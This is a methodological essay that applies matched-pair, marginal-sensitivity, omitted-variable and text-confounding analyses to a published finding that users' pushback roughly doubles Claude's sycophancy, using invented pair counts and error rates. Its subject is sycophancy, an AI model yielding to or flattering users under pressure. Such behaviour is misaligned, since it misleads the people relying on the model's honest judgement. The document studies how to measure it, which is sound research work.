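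A hidden factor biases the comparison most if it always raises the odds of pushback in the sycophantic conversation. The sycophantic conversation then has the pushback with probability Γ/(1 + Γ) in every discordant pair. The analyst uses that probability to calculate the chance of the observed count or a higher one. This chance is the worst-case p-value, the largest that any arrangement of the hidden factor could produce. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) still treats this as the classic framework for matched data.

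### A thousand constructed pairs

Anthropic has not published matched pairs, so this calculation assumes 1,000 hypothetical pairs with the rates from the guidance example and independent outcomes within each pair. Only the conversation with pushback is sycophantic in 0.18 × 0.91 ≈ 16.4% of pairs, and only the other one is in 0.82 × 0.09 ≈ 7.4%. That gives 164 pairs in favour of the claim and 74 against it. The analysis uses only these 238 discordant pairs and excludes the other 762, in which both conversations have the same outcome.

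| Gamma | Highest chance that the sycophantic conversation has the pushback | Expected number of such pairs out of 238 | Worst-case p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 119 | Below 0.00000001 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 143 | 0.003 |
| 1.76 | 64% | 152 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 67% | 159 | 0.23 |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level when gamma reaches about 1.76 under the normal approximation, or 1.75 with exact binomial probabilities. A hidden factor that raised the odds of pushback by 76% could therefore account for the result, but only if it were perfectly correlated with sycophancy.

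More pairs would raise this breakdown point, but only up to a limit. With unlimited data, the sycophantic conversation would have the pushback in 68.9% of discordant pairs. A hidden factor could produce that share without any effect of pushback if Γ/(1 + Γ) were at least 0.689, so the limit is a Γ of about 2.2. Rosenbaum calls this limit the design sensitivity and uses it to compare study designs. If all 5,900 conversations with pushback had partners and the rates stayed the same, the breakdown point would be about 2.0.

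Allowing for some hidden bias is especially important with large logs because, as Rosenbaum explains in *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity* (2012), even very small biases can seriously distort significance tests when the sample is large. Suppose that pushback has no effect but a hidden factor gives a constant bias with a gamma of 1.1. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, which assumes gamma is 1, would produce a false positive about 18% of the time with 238 discordant pairs, about 55% of the time with 1,400, and almost always with 24,000.

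Real matching would also change the counts. In the earlier calculation, adjusting for topic reduced the risk ratio from 2 to roughly 1.8. If the rates in the matched pairs were 18% and 10%, the breakdown point for 1,000 pairs would fall to about 1.58. Close matching can also make a result less sensitive to hidden confounding, because similar conversations tend to have the same outcome. Suppose the rates were still 18% and 9%, but both conversations were sycophantic in 45 pairs instead of 16. There would be fewer discordant pairs, but they would split 135 to 45, and the breakdown point would rise to about 2.26.

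### Translating gamma into two associations

Few hidden factors line up perfectly with the outcome, so a gamma of 1.76 is hard to judge by itself. Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber showed in 2009 how to restate it as two associations, a step they call amplification. Consider a discordant pair in which only one conversation has the hidden factor. Let the factor multiply the odds that this conversation is the one with pushback by g, and the odds that it is the sycophantic one by h. If pushback has no effect, the same conversation has both pushback and sycophancy in two cases:

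- The conversation with the factor has both, with probability gh / [(1 + g)(1 + h)].
- The conversation without the factor has both, with probability 1 / [(1 + g)(1 + h)].

Adding these and converting the total to odds gives

Γ = (gh + 1) / (g + h).

Each gamma therefore corresponds to a curve of possible factors. Rosenbaum, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Multiple Outcomes*, works through a gamma of 2.2, which is also the large-sample limit for our pairs. That value could come from a factor that multiplies the odds of exposure by 3 and the odds of the outcome by 7, or by 5 and 3.57 respectively. For the breakdown point of 1.76, the curve includes the following points.

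| Effect on the odds of pushback (g) | Effect needed on the odds of sycophancy (h) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 |

Neither number can be below 1.76. The values of 3.2 are odds ratios and allow for sampling error in 1,000 pairs, so they cannot be compared directly with the E-value of 3.41, which uses ratios of probabilities.

Conversation topic is a useful benchmark for the strength of a hidden factor. Relationship conversations have about 1.5 times the odds of pushback and about 4.6 times the odds of sycophancy of other conversations. Together these correspond to a gamma of 1.3, so a hidden factor as strongly associated with both as topic is would not overturn the result. Two such factors together would correspond to a gamma of 2.1, which is above the breakdown point, though few matched pairs might differ on both.

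Conversation length is a more serious threat. In the earlier invented example, where length alone produced almost the published pattern, long conversations had about 9 times the odds of pushback and 5.7 times the odds of sycophancy. Together, these correspond to a gamma of 3.6. An analyst who forgot to match on length could therefore get a highly significant result even if there were no effect.

No standard value of gamma makes a study convincing. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus*, which uses matching to study whether people buy the same food as their companions, reports breakdown points from 1.43 for a pastry with a breakfast drink to 7.22 for a condiment with lunch. The pushback result would be near the bottom of that range. It matters more whether someone can name an uncoded feature of the conversations that is as strong as the curve requires.

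### Typical pairs and worst-case pairs

Gamma limits the bias in the worst pair, so a few extreme pairs could make that limit very high. In a study with yes-or-no outcomes, the count depends on the average chance, across discordant pairs, that the sycophantic conversation has the pushback. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (Hasegawa and Small, 2017) shows that the analysis can be interpreted in terms of this average. The breakdown point of 1.76 then means an average chance of 64%, even if the chance is 90% in some pairs. In the invented length example, the average over unmatched pairs would be about 70%, equivalent to a gamma of 2.3 instead of 3.6. *Extended Sensitivity Analysis for Heterogeneous Unmeasured Confounding* (Fogarty and Hasegawa, 2017) lets the analyst limit both the typical bias and the largest one.

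The assumption of perfect alignment can also be too pessimistic. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) reexamines a 1964 study that matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers. In 110 pairs only the smoker died of lung cancer, and in 12 only the non-smoker did. The standard breakdown point of 5.6 rests on the assumption that in all 122 pairs the person who died carried a gene for smoking and the other person did not. But genetic studies find only modest associations with lung cancer. If each person's chance of carrying the gene must be between 10% and 90%, the breakdown point rises to 14.5.

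The same change strengthens the pushback result much less. In the worst case, the hidden factor is present in only the sycophantic conversation in 81% of discordant pairs, in only the other conversation in 1%, and in both or neither in 18%, where it has no influence. The chance that the sycophantic conversation has the pushback is then 0.1 + 0.8 × Γ/(1 + Γ). It reaches the critical 64% at a gamma of about 2.05, compared with 1.76 before. The smoking result gains more because it was much stronger to begin with. Reporting the higher gamma also requires a reason to believe the 10% and 90% limits, and an analyst who hasn't identified the hidden factor will struggle to give one.

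### Tan's marginal sensitivity model

Rosenbaum's test shows whether some effect exists but doesn't estimate its average size. Zhao and colleagues say that researchers usually get a confidence interval for the size by assuming that the effect is the same in every case. This is a poor assumption for pushback, since Claude may give way on some questions and not on others.

Tan's model allows effects to vary and gives bounds on their average. Let p be the probability of pushback given only the recorded features, and e the probability given the hidden factor as well. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that

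1/Λ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Λ.

The parameter Λ (lambda) is the most that learning about the hidden factor could change a conversation's odds of exposure from the overall odds for conversations like it. Gamma instead limits how much those odds can differ between two similar conversations.

Treating topic as the hidden factor shows how gamma and lambda differ. The odds of pushback are about 0.27 in relationship conversations, 0.18 in the others and 0.19 overall. Gamma would have to be at least 1.51, the ratio of the odds in relationship conversations to the odds in the others. Lambda would have to be at least 1.43, because it compares the odds in relationship conversations with the overall odds.

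Zhao and colleagues prove that any bound on gamma also holds for lambda. For example, if the odds for any two similar conversations differ by at most a factor of 2, each conversation's odds are also within a factor of 2 of the overall odds. The reverse doesn't hold, because with a lambda of 2, one conversation could have twice the overall odds and another half, which is a gamma of 4. An analyst who uses the same number in both models therefore makes a weaker assumption with lambda.

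### Bounds for the guidance figures

The guidance post doesn't give the joint counts needed for matching, but Tan's model works with the post's overall rates. As before, r₁ = 18% and r₀ = 9% are the observed rates of sycophancy with and without pushback, and m₁ and m₀ are the corresponding unobserved rates.

By Bayes' rule, a limit on the odds of exposure is also a limit on how far the unobserved outcomes can differ from the observed ones. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, state the result: the share of each outcome can change by at most a factor of lambda in either direction. For sycophancy, this means

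r₁/Λ ≤ m₁ ≤ Λr₁ and r₀/Λ ≤ m₀ ≤ Λr₀.

The same limits apply to the share of frank conversations, but they make no difference at the values that matter here. In effect, we reweight the conversations with pushback to stand in for what we didn't observe, counting the sycophantic ones between 1/lambda and lambda times as much.

With a lambda of 1.5, m₁ lies between 12% and 27%, and m₀ between 6% and 13.5%. About 15.7% of the conversations had pushback. If all of them had, the sycophancy rate would be at least 0.157 × 18% + 0.843 × 12% ≈ 12.9%. If none had, it would be at most 0.843 × 9% + 0.157 × 13.5% ≈ 9.7%. The average effect is therefore at least 3 percentage points. The opposite extremes give an upper bound of about 17 points.

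| Lambda | Average effect of pushback | Causal risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 1.33 to 3 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | −0.04 to 0.40 | 0.67 to 6 |

The claim breaks down at a lambda of 2. As lambda grows without limit, the interval widens to the worst-case bounds of −0.20 to 0.80.

The last column reflects the fact that, in this range of lambda, the causal risk ratio lies between the observed ratio divided by lambda and the observed ratio multiplied by lambda. The breakdown point is therefore the observed risk ratio, whatever the share of conversations with pushback, so the inconsistency in Anthropic's published figures doesn't affect it. Rounding and sampling error change it only as much as they change that ratio. It also doesn't matter whether we count sycophantic or frank conversations, a choice that changed the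 E-value a great deal.

The large-sample breakdown points of 2 for lambda and 2.2 for gamma describe the same situation. If pushback had no effect, the published rates would mean that the odds of containing pushback were twice the overall odds for sycophantic conversations and about 0.9 times the overall odds for frank ones. Lambda limits how far either kind can differ from the overall odds, so it must be at least 2. Gamma limits the ratio between the two kinds, so it must be at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2.

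### Calculating bounds with recorded features

If the log records topic, language and other features, the analyst should adjust for them at the same time. Tan's 2006 method found bounds by linear programming but did not allow for sampling error. Zhao and colleagues later proposed a fast procedure that does:

1. Estimate each conversation's probability of pushback from its recorded features.
2. Weight each conversation by the inverse of the probability of the exposure it had. If similar conversations have pushback 20% of the time, one with pushback gets a weight of 5, for itself and the four without pushback that it represents.
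3. Multiply the part of the weight that represents other conversations by any number from 1/Λ to Λ, and find the choices that make the estimated effect smallest and largest.
4. Draw many new samples from the log, with replacement, and repeat the steps on each. For a 95% interval, take the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

Every conversation has its own multiplier in step 3, but Zhao and colleagues show that the solution always gives one extreme multiplier to all outcomes above some cut-off and the other extreme to all those below it. The computer therefore has to try only the possible cut-offs, and a yes-or-no outcome has just one.

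These bounds can be much too wide because the procedure adjusts the weights of sycophantic and frank conversations separately. For the guidance figures with a lambda of 1.5, it gives an effect between roughly 0.00 and 0.22, so the claim seems to fail at 1.5 instead of 2. To make the effect small, the procedure divides the multiplier for sycophantic conversations by 1.5 and multiplies the frank one by 1.5. Each conversation with pushback then represents 8.2 conversations on average, although the log contains only 6.4 for each one. Rescaling the weights afterwards hides this contradiction but doesn't remove it. If the share of sycophantic conversations falls from 18% to 12%, the frank share has to be 88%, which is only 1.07 times the original 82%.

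Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, found the narrowest bounds that the data and a given lambda allow, called sharp bounds. In one of their examples, with a lambda of 2, the sharp interval runs from −0.27 to 0.27. The older procedure gives a wider interval, and the gap can grow without limit as the recorded feature becomes more variable. They warn that a claim may look fragile only because the bounds are loose. This happens to the pushback claim at 1.5.

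Valid weights must reproduce the average of every function of the recorded features. Dorn and Guo prove that only one of these infinitely many conditions matters for each bound on an average potential outcome. That condition involves a quantile of the outcome, the value that a certain share of similar cases fall below. If the analyst estimates the quantile badly, the bounds become too wide in large samples, not too narrow. Dorn and Guo's guarantees assume a continuous outcome, such as a sycophancy score. For yes-or-no outcomes, Dorn and colleagues give formulas that need only the estimated probabilities of exposure and outcome. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) extends the methods to large numbers of recorded features, with confidence intervals that remain valid if the model of the outcome is wrong but the model of the exposure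 is right.

Sharp bounds can narrow when the recorded features predict the outcome well, because less variation is left for a hidden factor to explain. The gain for sycophancy would probably be small. With a lambda of 1.5, the formula for yes-or-no outcomes gives narrower bounds only if the features pick out groups in which more than 40% of conversations are sycophantic. Even in spirituality, the domain with the highest rate, only 38% are. A label for whether the first answer was sycophantic could pick out such a group, which is another reason to record it.

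### Several conversations from one user

The p-values for the matched pairs are calculated as if each discordant pair were a separate toss of a possibly biased coin. Zhao and colleagues likewise assume that observations are independent. In many logs they aren't, because some people use a chatbot every day. A user who argues constantly and has a memory profile that makes Claude more agreeable could supply twenty pairs that all favour the claim but contain little more information than one pair.

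Suppose the 238 discordant pairs come from users with five pairs each, and the correlation between pairs from the same user is 0.3. The variance of the count is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times what the test assumes. Allowing for this lowers the breakdown point from 1.76 to about 1.58. The breakdown point would still approach 2.2 in large samples, but only if the sample grew by adding users rather than more conversations from the same users.

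Anthropic avoided this problem in the guidance study by filtering for unique users. The filter removed more than a third of the sample, which suggests that users averaged around 1.6 conversations over two months. With this filter, someone who asks for advice every day counts as much as someone who asked once, so the 18% and 9% rates are closer to averages over users than over conversations.

An analyst who wants to keep all the conversations can draw users instead of conversations in step 4 of the bootstrap, and include all of each selected user's conversations. This accounts for the dependence between one person's conversations if the log links them. Separate accounts belonging to the same person would still be treated as different users.

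Repeated conversations can also help, because the analyst can match conversations from the same user. Fogarty and Hasegawa apply their method to siblings, who share a family background. Two conversations from one user similarly share that person's temperament, and often their custom instructions. Comparing them removes any confounding from traits that stay the same, even if those traits are strong or nobody coded them. The comparison can still be confounded by things that change between conversations, such as how upset the user is or how one-sided a particular story is.

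Matching within users excludes everyone who always or never objects, so the result may not apply to the most and least argumentative people. If memory is on, an argument in one conversation can also change how Claude responds in the next, in which case the two are no longer separate tests of the same disposition.

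## Uncoded text as an omitted variable

Omitted-variable bounds limit a hidden factor's association with both pushback and sycophancy, whereas Rosenbaum's and Tan's models limit only its association with pushback. The bounds also measure the strength of these associations as an average over all conversations, so a few extreme conversations matter less. The method comes from regression, which many analysts already use to adjust for several coded features at once.

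Suppose an analyst predicts sycophancy (Y) from pushback (A) and from coded features such as topic and language (X). The analyst would also like to include U, an uncoded feature of the text such as how one-sided the user's story is. The full regression would be

Y = τA + βX + γU + error.

Without U, the coefficient on pushback comes out as τₛ instead of τ. The difference is the omitted-variable bias:

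τₛ − τ = γδ.

Here γ is the difference in sycophancy between conversations that differ by one unit of U but have the same pushback status and coded features. δ is the difference in U between conversations with and without pushback that have the same coded features. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise the product γδ as a factor's impact times its imbalance. In the toy case of warm and terse users, warmth had an impact of 0.4 and an imbalance of 0.6, which gave the false gap of 0.24.

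The formula can rule out some explanations in the guidance example. If half of the conversations with pushback and 30% of the others were one-sided, an imbalance of 0.2, one-sided stories would have to raise the sycophancy rate by 45 points to produce the whole 9-point difference. That is impossible because, with about a third of all conversations one-sided and an overall sycophancy rate of 10.4%, the gap could be at most 31 points.

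### The robustness value

Impact and imbalance depend on the units of U. If a classifier scores one-sidedness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 5, the imbalance doubles and the impact halves. They are also hard to use for describing several factors at once. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore measure both associations as shares of variance. Variance describes how much a feature differs between conversations, and for a yes-or-no feature with rate r it is r(1 − r).

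Let R²_A be the share of the variance in pushback that U explains, out of what the coded features leave unexplained. Let R²_Y be the share of the variance in sycophancy that U explains, out of what the coded features and pushback leave unexplained. Then

|bias| = √[R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A)] × (s_Y / s_A),

where s_Y and s_A are the standard deviations of the unexplained parts of sycophancy and pushback.

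The robustness value is the level that both shares must reach for the bias to equal the whole estimate. Its formula is

RV = ½[√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²],

where f² is the variance in the outcome that the exposure explains, divided by the variance left over. In the guidance example, pushback explains 0.09² × 0.157 × 0.843 ≈ 0.00107 of the variance in sycophancy and leaves 0.0922. This makes f² about 0.0116 and the robustness value about 0.10. A hidden factor that explained 10% of the remaining variance in both pushback and sycophancy would erase the association.

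An omitted factor that explains less than 10% of the remaining variance in both pushback and sycophancy can't erase the difference. One that explains about 5% of each would halve it. If one share is above 10% and the other below, the analyst has to use the full formula. At the extreme, a factor that explained all the remaining variance in sycophancy would need to explain only 1.1% of the remaining variance in pushback to erase the difference.

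Accounting for sampling error lowers the robustness value only slightly, to about 9.3% if the result must stay significant at the 5% level. The inconsistency in the published figures matters about as much, since a pushback share of 10% would give a value of 8.7%. Unlike the E-value, the robustness value is the same whether we count sycophantic or frank conversations.

Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes towards peace. The robustness value was 13.9%, or 7.6% after allowing for sampling error. They set no threshold for a good value. They argue that even 15% offers little reassurance in a poorly controlled comparison, because the researcher doesn't know enough to rule out confounding of that strength. The pushback comparison has a lower robustness value and no controls.

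### Why 10% is more than it sounds

A factor that explains 10% of the variation in a rare yes-or-no outcome is very strong, even though 10% sounds small. If a feature present in half of all conversations sat exactly at the robustness value, users would push back in 27% of conversations with the feature and 4% of those without it. Claude would be sycophantic in 21% of conversations with the feature and only 0.2% of those without it, so almost all sycophancy would have to occur where the feature was present.

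The next table puts the factors from earlier sections on the same scale.

| Factor | Share of pushback variance | Share of remaining sycophancy variance | Enough to erase the association? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship topic | 0.3% | 4% | No |
| Factor exactly at the E-value of 3.41 | 27% | 3% | Yes |
| Conversation length (invented figures) | 16% | 6% | Yes |
| Feature in half of conversations | 10% | 10% | Yes |

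Relationship conversations have almost four times the sycophancy rate of other conversations, yet topic explains only 4% of the variance. Similarly, a feature that raises the refusal rate twentyfold, from 0.5% to 10%, would explain only about 4% of the variance in refusals if 5% of requests had it. Someone used to risk ratios could therefore mistakenly conclude from a robustness value of 10% that almost any omitted variable would overturn the result.

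The randomness in a language model's word choice also limits how much a hidden factor can explain, because even a complete description of the input can't predict it. If the average rate of sycophancy is μ and no conversation has more than a probability m of being sycophantic, no description of the input can explain more than (m − μ)/(1 − μ) of the variance. With an average of 10.4%, this ceiling is 44% if m is 50% and about 11% if m is 20%. In the second case, a factor at the robustness value would have to capture nearly everything in the input that affects sycophancy.

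Averages do have an advantage when many weak factors act together. The combined associations of the four weak user traits described earlier exceeded the E-value, but the traits produced a risk ratio of only 1.19. Together they explain about 3% of the variance in pushback and 1.5% of the variance in sycophancy. From these figures, the omitted-variable formula limits their bias to roughly 2 percentage points, close to the bias they actually produce.

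The relationship gap has a higher robustness value, about 19%, but hidden confounding could still explain it. The hypothetical feature described earlier, which appears in 90% of relationship conversations and 5% of the others, explains 59% of the variance in topic. It would account for the whole gap if it explained just 3% of the remaining variance in sycophancy.

### A bound for flexible models

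Cinelli and Hazlett's formula applies to a linear regression, which gives pushback a single coefficient. If pushback matters more on some topics than on others, that coefficient is a weighted average that may not match the average effect. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a bound that also covers flexible machine-learning models:

|bias| ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_A × S.

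The analyst can calculate the scale S from the log but has to choose the other three terms. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variance in the outcome that the hidden factor explains. C_A reflects how much the factor would improve predictions of the exposure. ρ is the correlation between the errors that come from leaving the factor out of the two models, and setting it to 1 covers the worst case. In one of their examples, a hidden variable fully determines the exposure and explains all the remaining variance in the outcome, yet causes no bias. The errors are uncorrelated because the exposure depends on the variable's square and the outcome on the variable itself.

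The exact meaning of C_A depends on the claim. For the average effect over all conversations, C_A² is the proportional gain in average precision, where precision is 1/[e(1 − e)] and e is a conversation's probability of pushback. This measure gives great weight to conversations where pushback is very unlikely. The feature that splits conversations into pushback rates of 4% and 27% explains 10% of the variance in pushback, but the equivalent figure on the precision scale is 51%. The bound then allows a bias of 27 points, three times what the feature causes.

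If the claim covers only conversations where users pushed back, C_A² is the gain in the average odds of pushback, and the same feature scores 11%. An analyst who reports a robustness value should therefore say which effect the value refers to.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also compare their parameters with Tan's lambda, which applies to every conversation, although the bias depends only on averages. Lambda can be unbounded even when a hidden factor changes the odds very little on average. They still recommend the sharp bounds for Tan's model to anyone who believes a particular limit on lambda holds.

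*Bayesian Robustness Values for Modern Causal Panel Estimators via Riesz Representations* (2026) extends this kind of bound to panel data, which follow the same units over time. A version of this method might suit a log that links each user's conversations across months.

### Isolated effects of text

In a usage log, the omitted variable is usually some part of the text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) adapts the general bound to this case. It divides a text into the feature under study and everything else. The isolated effect is the feature's effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. The natural effect also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the feature. For pushback, that would be the one-sided detail people often add when they object.

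No model can adjust for every word, so the analyst uses a summary of the rest of the text, such as a list of word categories or an embedding (a long list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning). One model predicts the outcome from the feature and the summary. A second predicts the feature from the summary and supplies weights that make the two groups of texts comparable. The estimate is unbiased if either model is correct. If the summary leaves out something important, the bias satisfies

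bias² ≤ σ² × ν² × C_Y² × C_A².

The four terms are as follows.

- σ² is the fidelity term, the average squared error in predicting the outcome. A lower value means that the summary captures more of what matters.
- ν² is the overlap term, the average squared weight. It is high when the summary almost reveals whether a text has the feature, because a few unusual texts then have to represent many others.
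- C_Y is the analyst's assumption about how much the omitted text would improve the outcome model.
- C_A is the corresponding assumption about the weights.

Lin and colleagues define their own robustness value as the size of the estimate divided by σν. The bounds reach zero when the product of C_Y and C_A equals this value. For the guidance figures with no text summary, it is 0.09/0.835 ≈ 0.108. That is close to Cinelli and Hazlett's 0.102, but the two numbers are on different scales.

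Lin and colleagues developed the method for people's reactions to text. They assume that the text contains all the confounding, as it does when a labelling project assigns readers to passages at random. Applying the method to a model's answers extends it by putting the model in the reader's place, which is reasonable if the log includes the model's whole input and the analyst accounts for the model's settings. The summary must also stop at the user's objection, because anything later could be an effect of that objection.

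### Two experiments with text summaries

The first experiment used five sets of 1,000 Amazon reviews. Lin and colleagues created an artificial count of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, plus random noise, so they knew the true effect of each category. They then estimated one category's effect while including between two and nine of the others in the summary. The estimates generally got closer to the truth as the summary included more categories. The fidelity term also fell, the overlap term usually rose, and the robustness value increased. For several categories, however, the estimates came no closer until the summary contained more than about five others.

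They repeated the test with votes that depended on the categories in a more complicated way. For "netspeak", or internet slang, the robustness value barely changed up to six categories and then fell sharply, at about the point where the estimate began to move away from the true value. Adding the last category sharply increased the overlap term, because the summary then predicted too well which reviews contained slang.

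The second experiment used about 5,000 Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and a clinical trial was the benchmark. The team compared eleven ways of summarising the text, from simple word lists to embeddings. Almost all of the resulting estimates favoured tirzepatide, as the trial did, but every 95% confidence interval included zero.

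The MPNet embedding had a far higher overlap term than any other summary. When the team compressed it to 200 dimensions, overlap improved and the estimate moved inside the trial's confidence interval. The same happened with the RoBERTa embedding. The two summaries with the highest robustness values were seven health attributes that GPT-3.5 had extracted from the posts and a set of word categories built on an embedding. The word categories also came closest to the trial result, while the health attributes gave a conservative estimate.

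These results support using fidelity and overlap as diagnostics, but they are weaker evidence for choosing a summary by its robustness value. The estimate is in the numerator, so a summary that fails to remove confounding can score well because its estimate is too large. Some estimates of the overlap term were also negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to noise.

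### What a richer summary costs

Two invented summaries illustrate the trade-off between fidelity and overlap for pushback. The coarse summary in the table divides conversations into two equal groups, with pushback rates of 10% and 21.4%, and reduces the fidelity term by 5%. The rich summary divides them into groups with rates of 2% and 29.4% and reduces it by 20%. The estimated effect is 9 points with either summary.

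| Summary | Fidelity term | Overlap term, all conversations | Robustness value | Overlap term, pushback conversations only | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 | 7.6 | 0.108 | 7.6 | 0.108 |
| Coarse | 0.088 | 8.5 | 0.104 | 7.8 | 0.109 |
| Rich | 0.074 | 27.9 | 0.063 | 8.9 | 0.111 |

For a claim about all conversations, the rich summary nearly quadruples the overlap term, because in half of the log the 2% of conversations with pushback must represent the other 98%. Restricting the claim to conversations in which users objected avoids most of this increase, because it removes the need to estimate how Claude would have treated users who were very unlikely to object. Lin and colleagues made the same choice for the weight-loss posts.

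The robustness value can fall without the result becoming less secure, because C_Y and C_A refer to the text that the summary still omits, and a richer summary omits less. A value of 0.063 after adjusting for length, topic and Claude's first answer could be more convincing than 0.108 with no adjustment.

### Benchmarking against coded features

An analyst can judge whether a hidden factor could be strong enough by comparing it with features that the log records. The analyst removes one feature, such as length, language or politeness, fits the models again and sees how far the estimate moves. The loss of accuracy also gives values for C_Y and C_A. The analyst can then express the hidden factor's strength as a multiple of the removed feature's.

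Topic is the only such feature in the guidance figures. Adjusting for whether a conversation is about relationships reduces the difference from 9 points to about 8.1. A hidden factor would have to explain roughly ten times as much variance as topic, in both pushback and sycophancy, to erase the difference. That would be about 40% of the variance in sycophancy, close to the 44% ceiling calculated above.

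In the Darfur study, gender was a useful benchmark because the attackers singled out women for sexual violence and could see little else about a villager. A hidden factor as strong as gender would have left 77% of the estimate, and one three times as strong would have left 32%. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a less robust example, estimating that access to an employer's 401(k) pension plan raises people's savings by about $9,000. An unrecorded feature of employers could overturn this result if it were as strong as income, but not if it were a quarter as strong. They argue that a feature as strong as income is implausible, since people choose jobs largely for the salary.

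Few features of a conversation are so clearly the most important. Anthropic reported topic because the study was about topics, not because anyone had judged it the strongest predictor of pushback. In the invented length example, length explains only 1.5 times as much of the variance in sycophancy as topic does in the guidance figures, but more than 50 times as much of the variance in pushback. An analyst who had coded only topic would probably have dismissed a multiple of 50 as absurd. Cinelli and Hazlett warn about a related abuse, choosing a weak benchmark to make a result look secure.

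An informal benchmark, which uses the coded feature's observed associations without correction, can also give the wrong answer. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated data in which the exposure had no effect and the hidden factor was exactly as strong as the coded one. The unadjusted estimate was 0.5. The informal benchmark implied that such a factor would leave an effect of 0.31, while their corrected bound gave the right answer, zero. The informal version fails partly because adjusting for the exposure creates an association between its causes. If both length and one-sidedness lead to pushback, then among conversations with pushback, the short ones are more likely to be one-sided. This association can make the coded feature look weaker than it is.

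Their correction still assumes that the hidden factor is unrelated to the coded features, or else it covers only the part of that factor that the coded features don't explain. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) notes that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when coded and hidden features are correlated. These features are usually correlated in conversations, since one-sided stories tend to be longer and more common on some topics.

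### Oster's method

The economist Emily Oster proposed a popular alternative in 2019. It uses how far the estimate moves, and how much more of the outcome's variance the regression explains, when the analyst adds the coded features. If coded features that explain a lot of the variance barely move the estimate, hidden features may not move it much either. The analyst chooses values for delta, the ratio of selection on hidden features to selection on coded ones, and R_max, the maximum share of variance that all the features together could explain. Researchers often treat a result as robust if delta would have to exceed 1 to reduce the estimate to zero.

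When the associations are weak and delta is 1, the further correction is approximately

(movement in the estimate) × (R_max − R_coded) / (R_coded − R_uncoded),

where R_uncoded and R_coded are the shares of variance explained before and after adding the coded features. For pushback, adding topic moves the estimate by 0.9 points and raises the explained share from about 1% to 5%. If R_max is 10%, the corrected difference is still about 7 points. If R_max is 50%, the difference becomes negative. The sign changes at an R_max of about 40%, and the guidance figures don't show whether the true ceiling is higher or lower. Generating several answers to the same logged input would help to measure it.

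Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found a more basic problem, which is that the estimate can jump across zero without ever equalling it as delta changes. They re-examined a study of how social clubs contributed to the rise of the Nazi party. A delta of 0.586 is enough to make its estimate negative, although the estimate seems very secure if judged by the delta of −32 needed to make it exactly zero. They prove that a delta of 1 or less is always enough to allow the opposite sign unless the analyst also limits the size of the bias. The robustness value avoids this problem because its bounds widen continuously as the hidden factor gets stronger.

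Delta is also hard to interpret. Cinelli and Hazlett describe a hidden factor with half the coded feature's effect on both the exposure and the outcome. Delta is still 1 in this case, even though the hidden factor explains a quarter as much variance as the coded feature.

Oster's method and benchmarking both assume that coded features are a reasonable guide to hidden ones. This is doubtful for text, because developers tend to code what a classifier can label easily. A classifier can identify the language of a conversation almost perfectly, but it may be less reliable at judging whether a user's objection contains a good argument, which could matter far more to Claude's answer. An analyst with access to the log can partly test the assumption by treating each coded feature as hidden and predicting its strength from the others. If the features differ as much as topic and length do in the examples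 here, a multiple of two or three is too small an allowance for uncoded ones.

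## Misread labels and missing conversations

The claim that pushback doubles sycophancy could be wrong even if an analyst ruled out every hidden user factor. For the guidance study, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than human readers, to identify sycophantic conversations. If this grader makes more mistakes in conversations with pushback than in the rest, the results can show a difference even if Claude was equally sycophantic in both. The log also omits some conversations, which may differ from those it includes.

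### Correcting for known error rates

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly sycophantic conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of frank ones that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate of sycophancy is π, the grader will report a rate of

p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

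Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language models that grade other models' answers. The two error rates have to come from a hand-labeled sample.

The guidance post gives no error rates, so we can only illustrate the correction with rates from another task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). With that accuracy, the corrected sycophancy rates would be 17.6% with pushback and 6.9% without it, and the risk ratio would rise from 2 to about 2.5.

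The ratio rises whenever the grader has the same error rates in both groups. Sensitivity then cancels out, leaving (0.18 − f)/(0.09 − f), where f is the false-positive rate, or 1 minus specificity. The result can't be below 2, which is why researchers often assume that label errors only weaken an association.

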